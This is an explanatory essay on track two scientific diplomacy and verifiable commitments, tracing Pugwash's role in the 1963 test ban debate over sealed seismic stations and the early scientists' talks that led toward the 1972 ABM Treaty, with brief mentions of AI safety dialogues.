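# Track two scientific dialogues and verifiable commitments: Pugwash, Dartmouth, biosecurity and AI safety

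## Track one, track two and what counts as a verifiable commitment

Track two diplomacy consists of unofficial talks between private experts or former officials from countries in dispute, who hope to inform what their governments do. In 1957, researchers from both sides of the Iron Curtain met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, which gave its name to a long series of conferences. The Dartmouth Conference, which began in 1960, brought together prominent American and Soviet citizens. The early talks dealt mainly with nuclear weapons. Later dialogues covered chemical and biological weapons, then biosecurity (the effort to keep dangerous pathogens from causing harm by accident or design), and in recent years the safety of advanced artificial intelligence, which Chinese and Western scientists now discuss in similar meetings.

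Pugwash and Joseph Rotblat, its long-serving secretary general, shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, and admirers trace several arms control treaties to ideas that scientists first discussed at track two meetings. Some of that credit is probably fair, but a treaty signed after a conference may have had other causes, and many agreements include commitments that no one can verify.

### Who talks, and with what authority

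Track one means official talks between governments, in which diplomats, ministers or heads of state speak for their countries. Track two meetings bring together people who do not represent their governments. In track 1.5, private experts meet serving officials who attend in a personal capacity or without authority to negotiate. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), distinguishes track 1.5 from track two by the presence of serving officials. So does the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that runs both kinds of dialogue. An American–Chinese dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019 was track 1.5 by this rule, because active government and military officers took part alongside think-tank experts.

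The line between track one and track two varies in practice. Peter Jones, in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015), counts some meetings with officials "in their private capacities" as track two, and a professor from a one-party state may arrive with something close to instructions. It is usually worth checking the attendance list before trusting the label.

A back channel is a private route by which leaders pass messages or test ideas outside formal diplomacy. USIP's experts use the term loosely for all unofficial dialogue, but a back channel differs in carrying a leader's authority, even when the leader denies it. John Major told the House of Commons that sitting down with the Provisional IRA would turn his stomach, although his government had already opened secret discussions through intermediaries. Governments can also use track two meetings to pass messages or test ideas.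 Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, gave NPR an example in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). After military talks between the United States and China broke off in 2022, American officials used track two dialogues to float ideas for resuming them, then negotiated over those ideas through formal channels. Biden and Xi restored the talks in 2023.

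Unofficial diplomacy was already being practised when Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, introduced the term "track two" in a 1981 *Foreign Policy* article written with the psychiatrist William D. Davidson, as he recalls in Esalen's *Track II Diplomacy*. Official diplomacy was track one, so unofficial attempts to settle differences could be track two. Montville's *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006) quotes his own early description of the activity as "strategically optimistic, based on best case analysis". By 1987 he was more careful, and insisted that track two was no substitute for relations between governments. Its purpose was to help leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view, without the pressure of bargaining, and by preparing public opinion so that leaders could take risks for peace more safely.

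Jones thinks the word "diplomacy" was a mistake because it suggests that participants negotiate for someone. Officials have long disliked that idea. The Logan Act of 1799 still makes it a crime for an American citizen to deal with a foreign government without authority in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. George Shultz, Reagan's Secretary of State, recalled in his *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that he more than once had his department tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with some unofficial initiative. He also wrote that he joined such talks himself after leaving office and came to see them as a complement to official work.

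### How a dialogue reaches a government

In most dialogues, a small group meets quietly and repeatedly, often under an impartial convenor, and sets official positions aside to examine what lies beneath them. Organisers who want to influence policy look for retired senior officials, who can still get a hearing. This involves a trade-off that Jones calls the "autonomy dilemma" in *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015). People close to government can carry ideas into it but tend to share its views, while independent people think more freely but officials neither know nor trust them.

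Foundations and some governments, notably the American and Scandinavian ones, pay for much of this. The sums are small and mostly cover airfares and meeting costs, but they can still compromise a convenor. Jones holds that a convenor must refuse money that comes with conditions. Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a study of the Middle East and South Asia for RAND, the American research organisation, found that some of the most prominent Arab–Israeli groups could not have survived without American or other Western money. This reliance on Western money helps to explain why many officials in South Asia regarded the proposals as a foreign import.

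Participants report back through briefings, memos, speeches and newspaper articles. Kaye found no established mechanism for this in South Asia, only informal contacts. Ideas may spread better through people than through documents. A Pakistani general who had attended several dialogues and written a book in favour of cooperative security later became ambassador in Washington. Some of the negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had met years earlier in track two talks.

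### What a dialogue can produce

A meeting can produce a red line, an act or capability that the parties say must never be allowed. Scientists have recently proposed red lines for certain behaviours of AI systems. A red line takes a few sentences to write and can attract wide agreement, partly because it does not specify what would count as crossing it.

A shared technical vocabulary is less visible and may matter more. Two governments cannot limit missile defences, for example, while they mean different things by the term. Kaye judged shared vocabulary the main success of the Middle Eastern dialogues, noting that senior Iranian advisers gave talks that mirrored the language of cooperative security. Few policy changes followed, so a shared vocabulary alone is a poor sign that agreement is near.

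The rarest product is a method of checking. Verification is the means by which one party can find out whether another is keeping an agreement, and here scientists have something to offer that diplomats lack, because the question is often one of physics or chemistry. The methods fall into a few families:

- National technical means are a state's own instruments, used from outside the other's territory. American and Soviet satellites, for example, could photograph missile silos and count them.
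- On-site inspection puts foreign or international inspectors at the place where a breach might occur. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors kept a continuous watch outside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk.
- Cooperative monitoring relies on instruments or data that the monitored state agrees to provide, such as the sealed seismic stations that scientists at Pugwash proposed in 1962 for detecting underground nuclear tests.

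The verification method limits what a treaty can usefully forbid. Satellites can detect a missile silo but not a vial in a laboratory freezer.

A verifiable commitment, then, is an official undertaking specific enough to be broken, with an agreed or available way for others to detect the breach. No unofficial dialogue can make one, because its participants bind nobody. The most they can do is hand governments the parts. Four questions help to establish whether they did, and whether anything checkable came of it:

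1. Did the idea arise or mature in the unofficial channel?
2. Is there a record of officials taking it up?
3. Does it appear in an official text?
4. Can compliance with that text be checked?

India and Pakistan have an agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. According to Kaye, participants in track two forums discussed the measure before the two governments adopted it. This answers the first question in part, since the idea was discussed in the forums but may have been raised elsewhere too. The answer to the third question is clearly yes. The answer to the fourth is broadly yes, because a launch without notice is a definite breach and a neighbour's sensors have some chance of detecting it. The evidence is weakest on the second question. Kaye's summary offers no document showing how the idea got from the forum to the ministries, so the case for influence rests on the order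 of events.

### Why influence is hard to prove

That gap is typical. The meetings are private by design, and participants speak freely because nobody will quote them. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) note that many of the government records historians would need remain classified, and that people in or close to Pugwash wrote several of the existing accounts. Hostile accounts portray Western scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy, and the same shortage of records makes these hard to confirm or refute.

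Participants often have another way to reach policymakers. A physicist who attends a conference may later sit on a government advisory panel, and the conference deserves little or no credit for an idea that reaches a minister through the panel. Other causes act at the same time. Kaye found that dialogues make more progress when official peace processes are already moving and struggle when tension is high. The easing of tension that makes a treaty possible also makes the meetings easier to hold, so the two will tend to appear together even if neither causes the other.

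Generalising from famous cases also leads people to overrate ordinary track two dialogues. Writers return to Pugwash because treaties followed. Middle Eastern track two activities in the 1990s involved about 750 people, some 200 of them from the military, at roughly 100 events, but Kaye judged overall that such dialogues rarely lead to dramatic shifts in policy.

Historians want to know a dialogue's counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The best evidence comes from archives on both sides. A dated conference paper that proposes a provision, an internal memorandum that cites the paper and a treaty clause that matches the provision would together make a strong case. Matching text alone is weaker evidence, because two groups of competent engineers may well solve the same problem in the same way. Participants' recollections are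 the weakest. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in talks on military AI, told NPR that the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at the track two level. He may be right, but he was involved in the dialogue himself, and no participant is in a position to know that the agreement was possible only this way. Beran's account of the military talks carries somewhat more weight, since she describes what her own side of government did with the channel.

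### What scholars make of it

The most influential theory comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. His *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of *International Organization* defined an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a common policy project. In Haas's theory, leaders who do not understand a technical problem may not know where their own interests lie, so they turn to experts who can tell them. Experts who then win posts in ministries and international secretariats can make their view last.

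Haas also set a strict standard of proof. A researcher must identify the members and their beliefs, trace what they did, show that they influenced decision makers at particular times, and identify credible alternative outcomes that their influence prevented. The researcher must also test rival explanations and make comparisons with countries where the experts were not active. Few studies of track two come near this standard. In *Evaluating Track II Approaches to Security Diplomacy in the Asia Pacific*, Simon (2001) used Haas's theory to study a network of national committees that advises an Asian security forum, and found some support for it in innovation, early warning and consensus building.

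Emanuel Adler applied the theory to nuclear weapons in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), published in the same special issue. He argued that American experts worked out the idea of arms control, that their government selected it as a basis for negotiation, and that it then spread to the Soviet Union and into the 1972 treaty on missile defence. His account supports the influence of experts more clearly than that of international dialogue. If the idea matured among Americans at home, a forum like Pugwash may have helped to spread it without having produced it.

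Jones, who writes as a practitioner, claims less for track two than many practitioners do. He doubted that it caused the Iran deal negotiations but was certain that it helped set the stage by making officials familiar with each other and with each other's concerns. A historian could check which people took part in both the dialogues and the negotiations, but it is much harder to establish whether officials who had not met beforehand would have failed to reach the same deal.

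Sceptics go further and suspect that leaders use these channels only after they have decided what they want. Haas himself gives them some support. He reports that earlier scholars who studied informal alliances between officials of different countries found plenty of channels but could not show that activity in them independently influenced outcomes, and that the links faded as issues became more politically important. Beran's story fits the sceptics' view rather well, since Washington wanted to resume the military talks and used an unofficial meeting to find out on what terms it could.

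Jones accepts that unofficial ideas do best when a government is already looking for new ones, but replies that dialogue can help create such moments by training a group of credible people who are ready to argue for a change. Haas takes a position somewhere between Jones and the sceptic, arguing that expert networks shape the form of particular policies, while the distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow them. Dates can sometimes decide between these views. If a leader privately decided on a policy before the scientists proposed it, the evidence favours the sceptic, at least on where the aim came from. The scientists may still have supplied the details, which matter a good deal in an agreement that others must be able to check.

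## Pugwash and the nuclear test ban, 1957–1963

The test ban is a good case to try the four questions on because the record is unusually full. Kennedy and Khrushchev argued over a Pugwash proposal in private letters that are now public, and Kennedy taped the meeting where he asked his science adviser whether the proposal would work.

### Origins and working methods

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, far more than its designers expected. Radioactive debris, or fallout, came down on a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone. The crew fell ill with radiation sickness and one man died. Newspapers around the world covered the accident, and scientists began to challenge official claims that fallout posed little danger to health.

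In July 1955 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a public appeal, later known as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, urging scientists to hold a conference to assess the danger of nuclear weapons. He had worked on it with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist who led a Communist-run federation of scientific workers. Eleven people signed the appeal, most of them Nobel laureates, including Albert Einstein. Russell wanted the conference to look politically neutral, so he kept the federation's name off it.

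Russell first planned to hold the meeting in New Delhi, but the Suez crisis of 1956 prevented this. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate, had already offered to pay for a meeting at his estate in Pugwash, and Russell accepted. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union and China, met there for several days in July 1957. Among other things, they called for a suspension of bomb tests.

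The partnership with Eaton did not last. He saw the meeting as one of his own series for thinkers of every kind, while the scientists wanted to stick to science. He also attacked American policy loudly, and in a 1958 television interview he compared the FBI to the Gestapo. Conservative commentators in the United States began describing the conferences as Soviet propaganda. As the conferences entered their third year, Pugwash's governing body, the Continuing Committee, cut its ties with him because, as Kraft and colleagues explain, the association was damaging its claim to neutrality. The break left Pugwash short of money. An Austrian foundation paid for much of two conferences, some donors gave anonymously, and organisers saved on fares by meeting next to large scientific congresses. In the 1960s the national science academy of the host country usually paid, which gave governments a way to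 be involved again, since academies often acted as go-betweens for scientists and the state.

The Continuing Committee chose the topics and participants. For three to five days, participants gave papers and debated them in private, sometimes heatedly, then published a statement of findings and recommendations for politicians and the public. Attendance rose from 22 in 1957 to 175 at the tenth conference, in London in 1962. Everyone formally attended as an individual, but the Communist countries sent official delegations, and in 1971 the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman doubted that Pugwash always counted as non-governmental. A Soviet scientist's agreement in London could therefore mean more than an American's, because it probably had official approval.

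### What official scientists had already done

In the summer of 1958, well before the London meeting, Eastern and Western governments sent scientists to the Conference of Experts in Geneva to work out whether anyone could secretly break a test ban. The scientists concluded that a worldwide network of some 170 control posts on land, with a few more on ships, could catch most violations if inspectors could also visit the sites of suspicious events. Underground tests were the hard case because they shake the ground much as earthquakes do. The experts thought their system could catch explosions down to about five kilotons, roughly a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

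That optimism faded as new American data suggested that distinguishing small explosions from earthquakes was harder than the experts had supposed. The American physicist Albert Latter also worked out that a bomb fired inside a large cavity would send out a much weaker signal, an effect known as decoupling. In May 1960 the governments convened another group of official scientists to compare research programmes. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a study of the negotiations based on official records and interviews, describes the early sessions as friendly and candid. On 16 May the summit between Khrushchev and the Western leaders collapsed over American U-2 spy flights. The scientists kept meeting for some days, and Mikhail Sadovsky, for the Soviet side, admitted that explosions much smaller than five kilotons would be hard to detect and identify. On 27 May,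 however, the Soviet diplomat Semyon Tsarapkin announced that his country saw no need for the research its scientists had just presented, leaving them with nothing to offer at the last session.

So seismologists on both sides already had a common technical language by 1960, which they had acquired in official meetings. The governments had also begun to negotiate the number of inspections and control posts. In July 1960 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year on its territory, while the United States wanted twenty. In August it proposed fifteen control posts on Soviet soil for the first phase of the system, while the Americans wanted twenty-one. These offers lapsed over the next two years. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and by 1962 Khrushchev maintained that each country could police a ban with its own instruments, without any outsiders.

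### The sealed seismic station

The London conference met from 3 to 7 September 1962, and a group of its participants signed a statement proposing that seismic instruments, soon known as "black boxes", be placed in the earthquake zones of the nuclear powers. A distant seismometer may record a tremor without showing what caused it, while one close to the event usually shows the cause. The instruments would therefore clear up many doubtful cases, but somebody had to look after them.

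Under the proposal, the host government would install the automatic stations without foreign staff. Each station would record ground movements with instruments sealed against tampering. From time to time, the host would send the instruments back to an international commission, which would check and repair them. The commission would also receive all the records for analysis.

Sealed seismometers addressed a suspicion on each side. Soviet leaders feared spying by foreign staff at control posts and by inspectors travelling between sites, and a sealed instrument could not spy on its surroundings. American officials feared that a government running its own seismometers would edit the results, but tampering would show on the seal, so the suspected government could hold the evidence itself.

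Three weeks after the conference, Khrushchev took up the idea in a secret letter, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962). He credited the scheme to two British scientists, the geophysicist Sir Edward Bullard and Sir William Penney, who had led the building of Britain's atomic bomb. He described it as "a sort of mechanical control without men". He would accept such stations near the borders of the nuclear states, and two or three on the territory of each. He added that American and Soviet scientists at Pugwash had approved, so governments could now move quickly.

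Kennedy discussed the letter the next day, 29 September, with two former ambassadors to Moscow, and then called in Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser. The transcript is in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*. Wiesner did not know about the secret correspondence, and Kennedy told him only that the argument came from "one of their people". Wiesner already had the London statement and had ordered a study of it. The signatories had asked for "enough" stations without giving a number. Wiesner thought the system needed scores or hundreds, and said that two or three "won't do any good". Kennedy asked whether the Soviets could interfere with the instruments. Wiesner answered that this would be difficult because stations outside the country would pick up the same events and provide a check on the signal.

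Wiesner also mentioned a thorough study, made "a couple of years ago", of what 100 or 200 unmanned stations could do, so American officials had evidently considered the device long before the London meeting. The meeting added Soviet assent, which mattered because Khrushchev had been refusing any international equipment on Soviet soil. Even so, two or three unmanned stations gave the West far less than the fifteen control posts the Soviet Union had proposed in 1960.

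Wiesner gave the fullest technical assessment in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, written in the second half of 1962. He estimated that distant stations would leave about 75 Soviet tremors above magnitude 4.0 unexplained each year. That magnitude corresponded to an explosion of about two kilotons in the soft rock of the Nevada test site. A network of 100 well-placed automatic stations would cut the number to perhaps 20. Adding more would hardly help, because the remaining 20 would be natural events that looked just like explosions. Six or ten good stations might achieve about half the improvement of the 100-station network, a more optimistic estimate than he had given Kennedy in conversation.

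Wiesner noticed, however, that the host would install the boxes, and a dishonest host could set up an intact instrument so that an explosion looked like an earthquake. Someone would have to inspect the stations too. He calculated that if the Soviets had rigged one station in ten, ten random visits would give inspectors roughly a two in three chance of catching the fraud in the first year. Those were decent odds, but the visits would bring foreigners back into the Soviet Union, which the boxes were supposed to avoid. He advised Kennedy to leave the boxes out of the American proposal, and to discuss them only if the Soviets raised the idea and would allow inspection of the equipment.

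Kennedy replied in October, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, that the Pugwash suggestions were worth "intensive development". But he wrote that the system would need many more than two or three stations, along with a modest number of on-site inspections.

### The quarrel over inspections

The Cuban missile crisis broke out days later. After it ended, Khrushchev wrote again on 19 December 1962, this time accepting two or three inspections a year and three automatic stations at places he named. He presented the black box as a British proposal to which the United States had agreed.

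Kennedy rejected that account in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), a reply dated 28 December 1962 that both governments released the following month. He wrote that he had heard of the scheme as a Soviet proposal, and that the Americans who signed the London statement had spoken only for themselves, had not consulted officials, and included no seismologist. British Pugwash (2025) gives a third version, in which American and Russian scientists developed the idea together. The confusion is understandable for a text that a committee wrote in five days, but it did harm, because Khrushchev treated the signatures as a sign of what Washington would accept when Washington had authorised nothing.

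The second misunderstanding was about the number of inspections. Khrushchev believed that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had told a Soviet deputy minister that two to four might be enough. Dean insisted that he had only ever mentioned eight to ten, and Kennedy pointed out that even this was far below the earlier American demand for twelve to twenty. Accounts of the dispute often give the American figure as seven, but that was Washington's position later, in 1963. In the December letters, the Soviet figure is two or three and the American figure is eight to ten.

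The two leaders also disagreed about where to put the stations and where to allow inspections. Khrushchev's three sites lay outside the most active earthquake zones, so the stations would detect more events without identifying the cause of many of them. Kennedy asked for several stations near Kamchatka, in the far east, and several near Tashkent. Khrushchev wanted to confine inspections to earthquake regions, but Kennedy answered that tremors were most suspicious where earthquakes hardly ever happened. On 7 January Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations, but he repeated that he saw no real need for inspections and had accepted them only to reach an agreement.

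Three inspections a year would have made a series of secret tests risky but given much less protection against a single test. Suppose that a good network left 20 events a year unexplained, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random and never missed the evidence. Three inspections would then have about a 60 per cent chance of hitting at least one test, and ten would have about 98 per cent. If only one of the 20 events were a test, the chances would be 15 and 50 per cent. Wiesner had told Bohlen, one of the ambassadors, much the same in September, saying that anyone could get away with one or two explosions but probably not with a long series. He did not think underground tests were very valuable. The government, he said, had "a political problem here at home", and a treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. In his memorandum he had written that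 he could not imagine fewer than three inspections being reasonable, so his lowest figure was within Khrushchev's offer.

Officials then tried to close the gap. American, Soviet and later British representatives held ten meetings in New York and Washington between 14 and 31 January 1963, according to an *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian at the State Department. The Office's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records that the chief American representative, William Foster, even suggested automatic stations on American soil, though he called the number of inspections the "key item". Six days later the Americans repeated that two or three inspections were not enough. In February a Soviet diplomat read out a memorandum from Khrushchev that allowed at most two or three stations and two or three inspections, with the inspections by invitation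 only. The talks went no further. The negotiators had discussed sealed stations without agreeing to install them, and foreign scientists did not set up seismic instruments near a Soviet test site until 1986, in Kazakhstan.

### What the 1963 treaty covers

The leaders settled for a partial ban that did not need the black box. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground tests unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state that conducts them. Negotiators initialled the text in Moscow on 25 July 1963, foreign ministers signed it on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, counts 125 parties today.

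The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how to verify them. They had stopped arguing about verification in the three other settings before the London conference met. Khrushchev noted in his September letter that the United States no longer demanded international control there, since each side could detect such tests with its own instruments. The treaty therefore sets up no control posts, inspections or commission. The parties rely on national technical means, which can detect a flash in the sky or fallout drifting over a border well enough to make the commitment verifiable.

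The idea of a partial ban did not come from the London conference either. On 27 August 1962, a week before the conference opened, the United States and Britain tabled two draft treaties in Geneva, one of them limited to the atmosphere, outer space and water. In September Khrushchev objected on political grounds. He would sign such a treaty only if both sides also suspended underground tests while talks continued, and he suggested a suspension of up to five years. Kennedy refused because he would not send the Senate a treaty that might lapse if the talks failed. Khrushchev dropped the condition in a speech in East Berlin on 2 July 1963, which made agreement possible.

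### How much credit Pugwash deserves

British Pugwash writes in a booklet that the conferences "have been widely credited with laying the foundations" for the test ban treaty. A 1972 Soviet assessment in the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov also lists the treaty among the results of Pugwash proposals. The assessment is reproduced in slides hosted by the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. Millionshchikov led the Soviet Pugwash group, so he was reporting on his own work.

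The black box does well at first on the four questions. The idea gained East–West support in an unofficial meeting, and within weeks both heads of government were discussing it by name, which is better evidence of uptake than exists for most dialogues. It fails on the third question because the treaty contains nothing like it. Pugwash's best-documented contribution was to the talks on a comprehensive ban, which the leaders failed to reach.

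Public concern about fallout explains the partial ban more directly. *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (von Hippel, 2025), an American physicist's talk to a Pugwash meeting, argues that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged, and gives the 1963 treaty as its first example. The treaty's terms support this explanation, since they ban the tests that spread fallout and allow those that do not. Kennedy told Khrushchev in October 1962 that fallout was a "cause of grave concern to all peoples". Pugwash contributed to this concern, since its conferences were among the first places where scientists from both blocs compared data on radiation and health, but so did the press and the protest movements.

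The missile crisis changed the leaders' priorities. On 28 October 1962, as it eased, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that they should give priority to "the great effort for a nuclear test ban". Another *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian quotes the message. Khrushchev opened his December letter by saying that, with Cuba behind them, they could solve the far simpler question of a test ban. He had accepted automatic stations in September, before the crisis, so the crisis cannot explain that step, but he offered inspections after it. Deepening hostility between Moscow and Beijing probably gave him a further reason to seek an understanding with the West in 1963.

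Norman Cousins, editor of the American magazine *Saturday Review* and a founder of the Dartmouth Conference, met Khrushchev in Moscow in December 1962, on a mission that also involved the Vatican, and again at the Black Sea in April 1963. On the second visit he carried Kennedy's assurance that the dispute over inspections had been an honest misunderstanding. By Cousins's account, Khrushchev replied that he had talked his ministers into three inspections because he believed the Americans would accept that number, and had then looked foolish when the Americans asked for eight. Cousins advised Kennedy to try a fresh approach and sent him ideas for a speech. At American University in Washington on 10 June, Kennedy announced high-level talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere.

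Pietrobon (2016), in *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy*, credits this mediation with a part in the breakthrough. Cousins acted more as a back channel than as a track two participant, since he carried messages for a president. His role fits the timing of the treaty better than anything that happened in London, because it concerns the months when Khrushchev changed course. But much of the story rests on Cousins's own memoir, and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had also been pressing for high-level talks. Macmillan and Kennedy jointly proposed them to Khrushchev in April 1963.

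Historians have been more careful than the institutions about Pugwash's influence. The fullest survey of their work is Rubinson (2019), *Pugwash literature review*, which the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy supported through a grant to the Urban Institute. Rubinson found that historians link Pugwash above all with the 1963 treaty and the 1972 treaty on missile defence, and he cited people close to the negotiations who credited it directly. He noted that Pugwash is hard to study because its meetings were private, the organisation was sprawling and it had no central archive. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, wrote for the funder that the survey made "a fairly strong case" for influence on national and international politics. He added that the survey was a review of other people's books, and that he had not examined a detailed case for the impact. The negotiators'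 testimony is some evidence of influence, but the letters of 1962 show that even the principals could be imprecise about what Pugwash had proposed.

Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, who worked from Rotblat's papers and brought together studies of six countries, conclude that Pugwash "arguably achieved" influence on the climate of opinion in which governments make policy, and may also have influenced policy directly. They see its main contribution as making East–West conversation possible at all. They find that officials on both sides came to see it as useful only gradually, over the 1960s and 1970s, so many of them still distrusted it in 1962. *Pugwash in the 21st Century* is more reserved, referring in passing to the organisation's "modest impact on world politics", though it grants that the cold war was its time of significant achievement.

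The evidence supports a smaller role for Pugwash in the test ban than "instrumental" implies. Pugwash gave Khrushchev a respectable reason to accept foreign-checked instruments on Soviet soil, and both governments something new to discuss in a stalled negotiation. The partial treaty could quite plausibly have come about without it. Soviet records might change that estimate. Within three weeks of the London conference, someone told Khrushchev that its American supporters were "very prominent". If the same person also persuaded him that the box was safe to accept, the evidence linking the conference to the Kremlin would be much stronger than the letters alone.

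## Scientists' talks on missile defence and the 1972 ABM Treaty

Pugwash also has a claim to some credit for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. At first sight this claim is stronger than the one for the test ban, because no treaty ever included the black box, while American scientists were arguing for limits on missile defence at Pugwash meetings more than eight years before the two governments agreed on any.

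### Why a defence can speed up an arms race

Before nuclear weapons, a defence did not have to be perfect to be useful. Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency in the early 1960s, gave the Battle of Britain as an example of a successful defence in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina, 1986* (Ruina, 1986). An air force that loses one bomber in ten on every raid soon has to stop raiding, but a country that intercepts nine nuclear warheads in ten may still lose its largest cities to the rest.

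An imperfect defence can also provoke the other side into building more warheads. Suppose country A wants to be able to land 100 warheads on country B even after a surprise attack that destroys half of A's force. A needs 200 warheads. If B then builds a defence that can stop 50, A needs 150 survivors to land 100, and therefore a force of 300. A has to add 100 warheads to offset a defence that stops 50. In general, if A wants R warheads to land, a share s of its force survives, and B can intercept I, then A needs (R + I) / s warheads.

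Uncertainty makes this worse, because A's planners cannot test B's defence and will probably assume that it works well. If they prepare for a defence that stops 100 warheads, they will build 400. If the defence then fails completely, 200 warheads will land on B, twice as many as if B had built no defence. B also sees A's force doubling and has to guess why.

The other half of the argument concerns a crisis. Gell-Mann argued that a country with a defence might be tempted to strike first, hoping to cope with whatever the enemy had left, although it could never cope with the full arsenal. Suppose A still has 200 warheads and B can intercept 100. If B strikes first and destroys half of A's force, it can intercept the rest, and none land on B. If B waits and A strikes first, 100 warheads land on B. Both governments can work this out, and each knows that the other can.

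American officials accepted only part of this. In March 1967 Harlan Cleveland, the American ambassador to NATO, told the allies that the Soviet Union was virtually certain to respond to an American defence. But Cleveland (1967), in *Statement by Ambassador Cleveland at Special Meeting of the Council*, also reported Pentagon calculations in which neither side could escape terrible losses by striking first, with or without defences. The two views are compatible because the temptation to strike first depends on the size of the forces. If A had 2,000 warheads in the example, 900 would land on B even after a surprise attack. A defence that hardly matters against thousands of warheads becomes dangerous if both sides cut their forces to a few hundred, and in 1963 Soviet scientists were proposing to combine missile defences with cuts of this kind.

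### Dubrovnik and Udaipur

At the Pugwash conference in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia, in September 1963, the Soviet delegates wanted each superpower to keep a few long-range missiles through the third and final stage of disarmament. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had proposed this "minimum deterrent" at the United Nations in 1962, and Pugwash (1964) wrote in its newsletter that there was "little doubt" its conferences had inspired him. At Dubrovnik the Soviet scientists added missile defences for cities to this proposal.

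This startled some of the Americans. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, wrote a two-page reply, which Pugwash included in proceedings that it sent to heads of state as well as participants. Meselson argued that a race in offensive missiles tends to limit itself, because beyond a certain point extra bombs make no difference. Defences around cities would remove that limit. Each country would race the other while its own offensive and defensive engineers competed, and both countries would become more secretive. He called on both to hold back even before a formal agreement could be negotiated.

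The physicist Freeman Dyson had supplied much of the paper's analysis. In their letters, Dyson and Meselson (1963) report that the Soviet physicist Lev Artsimovich was delighted with the paper and said that a world of pure scientists would accept it at once, but that ordinary people want to protect their homes. In another working group, American arguments made little impression on the Soviet members. Dyson rejected a mutual ban as impossible and hoped only that each side could learn not to be frightened by the other's defences.

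The next conference met in Udaipur, India, in late January 1964. Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, a theoretical physicist, presented a paper arguing that missile defences would drive the arms race and proposing that the two powers not build them. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, recalled almost four years later that his side had opposed the idea without thinking it worth analysing. He said memories of wartime destruction were too vivid for Soviet scientists to tell their own public to go without protection.

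The same proposal had already reached the Soviet government by an official route. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, quotes the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Over lunch on 16 January 1964, William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, suggested to Dobrynin that both countries renounce major missile defences, which Foster thought would cost at least $15–20 billion. So the idea did not originate in Pugwash, but Pugwash could offer time and a less suspicious setting for the argument, because Soviet scientists could question the Americans at length and return the following year with objections.

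### Kosygin objects

By the end of 1966 the American government was under pressure to build a missile defence of its own. *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a draft memorandum from Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to President Johnson, listed the reasons. The Soviet Union was deploying long-range missiles faster than American analysts had forecast and had begun to install interceptors around Moscow, and China had tested a nuclear-armed missile. Johnson decided to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first.

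On 18 January 1967 Dobrynin replied that his government would listen to proposals if they covered offensive missiles as well as defences. Johnson accepted this condition within days. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, confirmed in a letter at the end of February that he was willing to discuss both.

Earlier that month he had told British ministers in London that the American reasoning was "obscurantism and misanthropy", since it seemed to imply that there was no point in protecting people when killing them was cheaper. According to American notes of the British record, in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), he also said he "fully understood" the view that defences stimulate the other side to build more offensive weapons. He did not want to develop missile defences, he said, because they were very costly. But he objected to limiting defences alone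 because he expected both countries to spend the money saved on offensive missiles.

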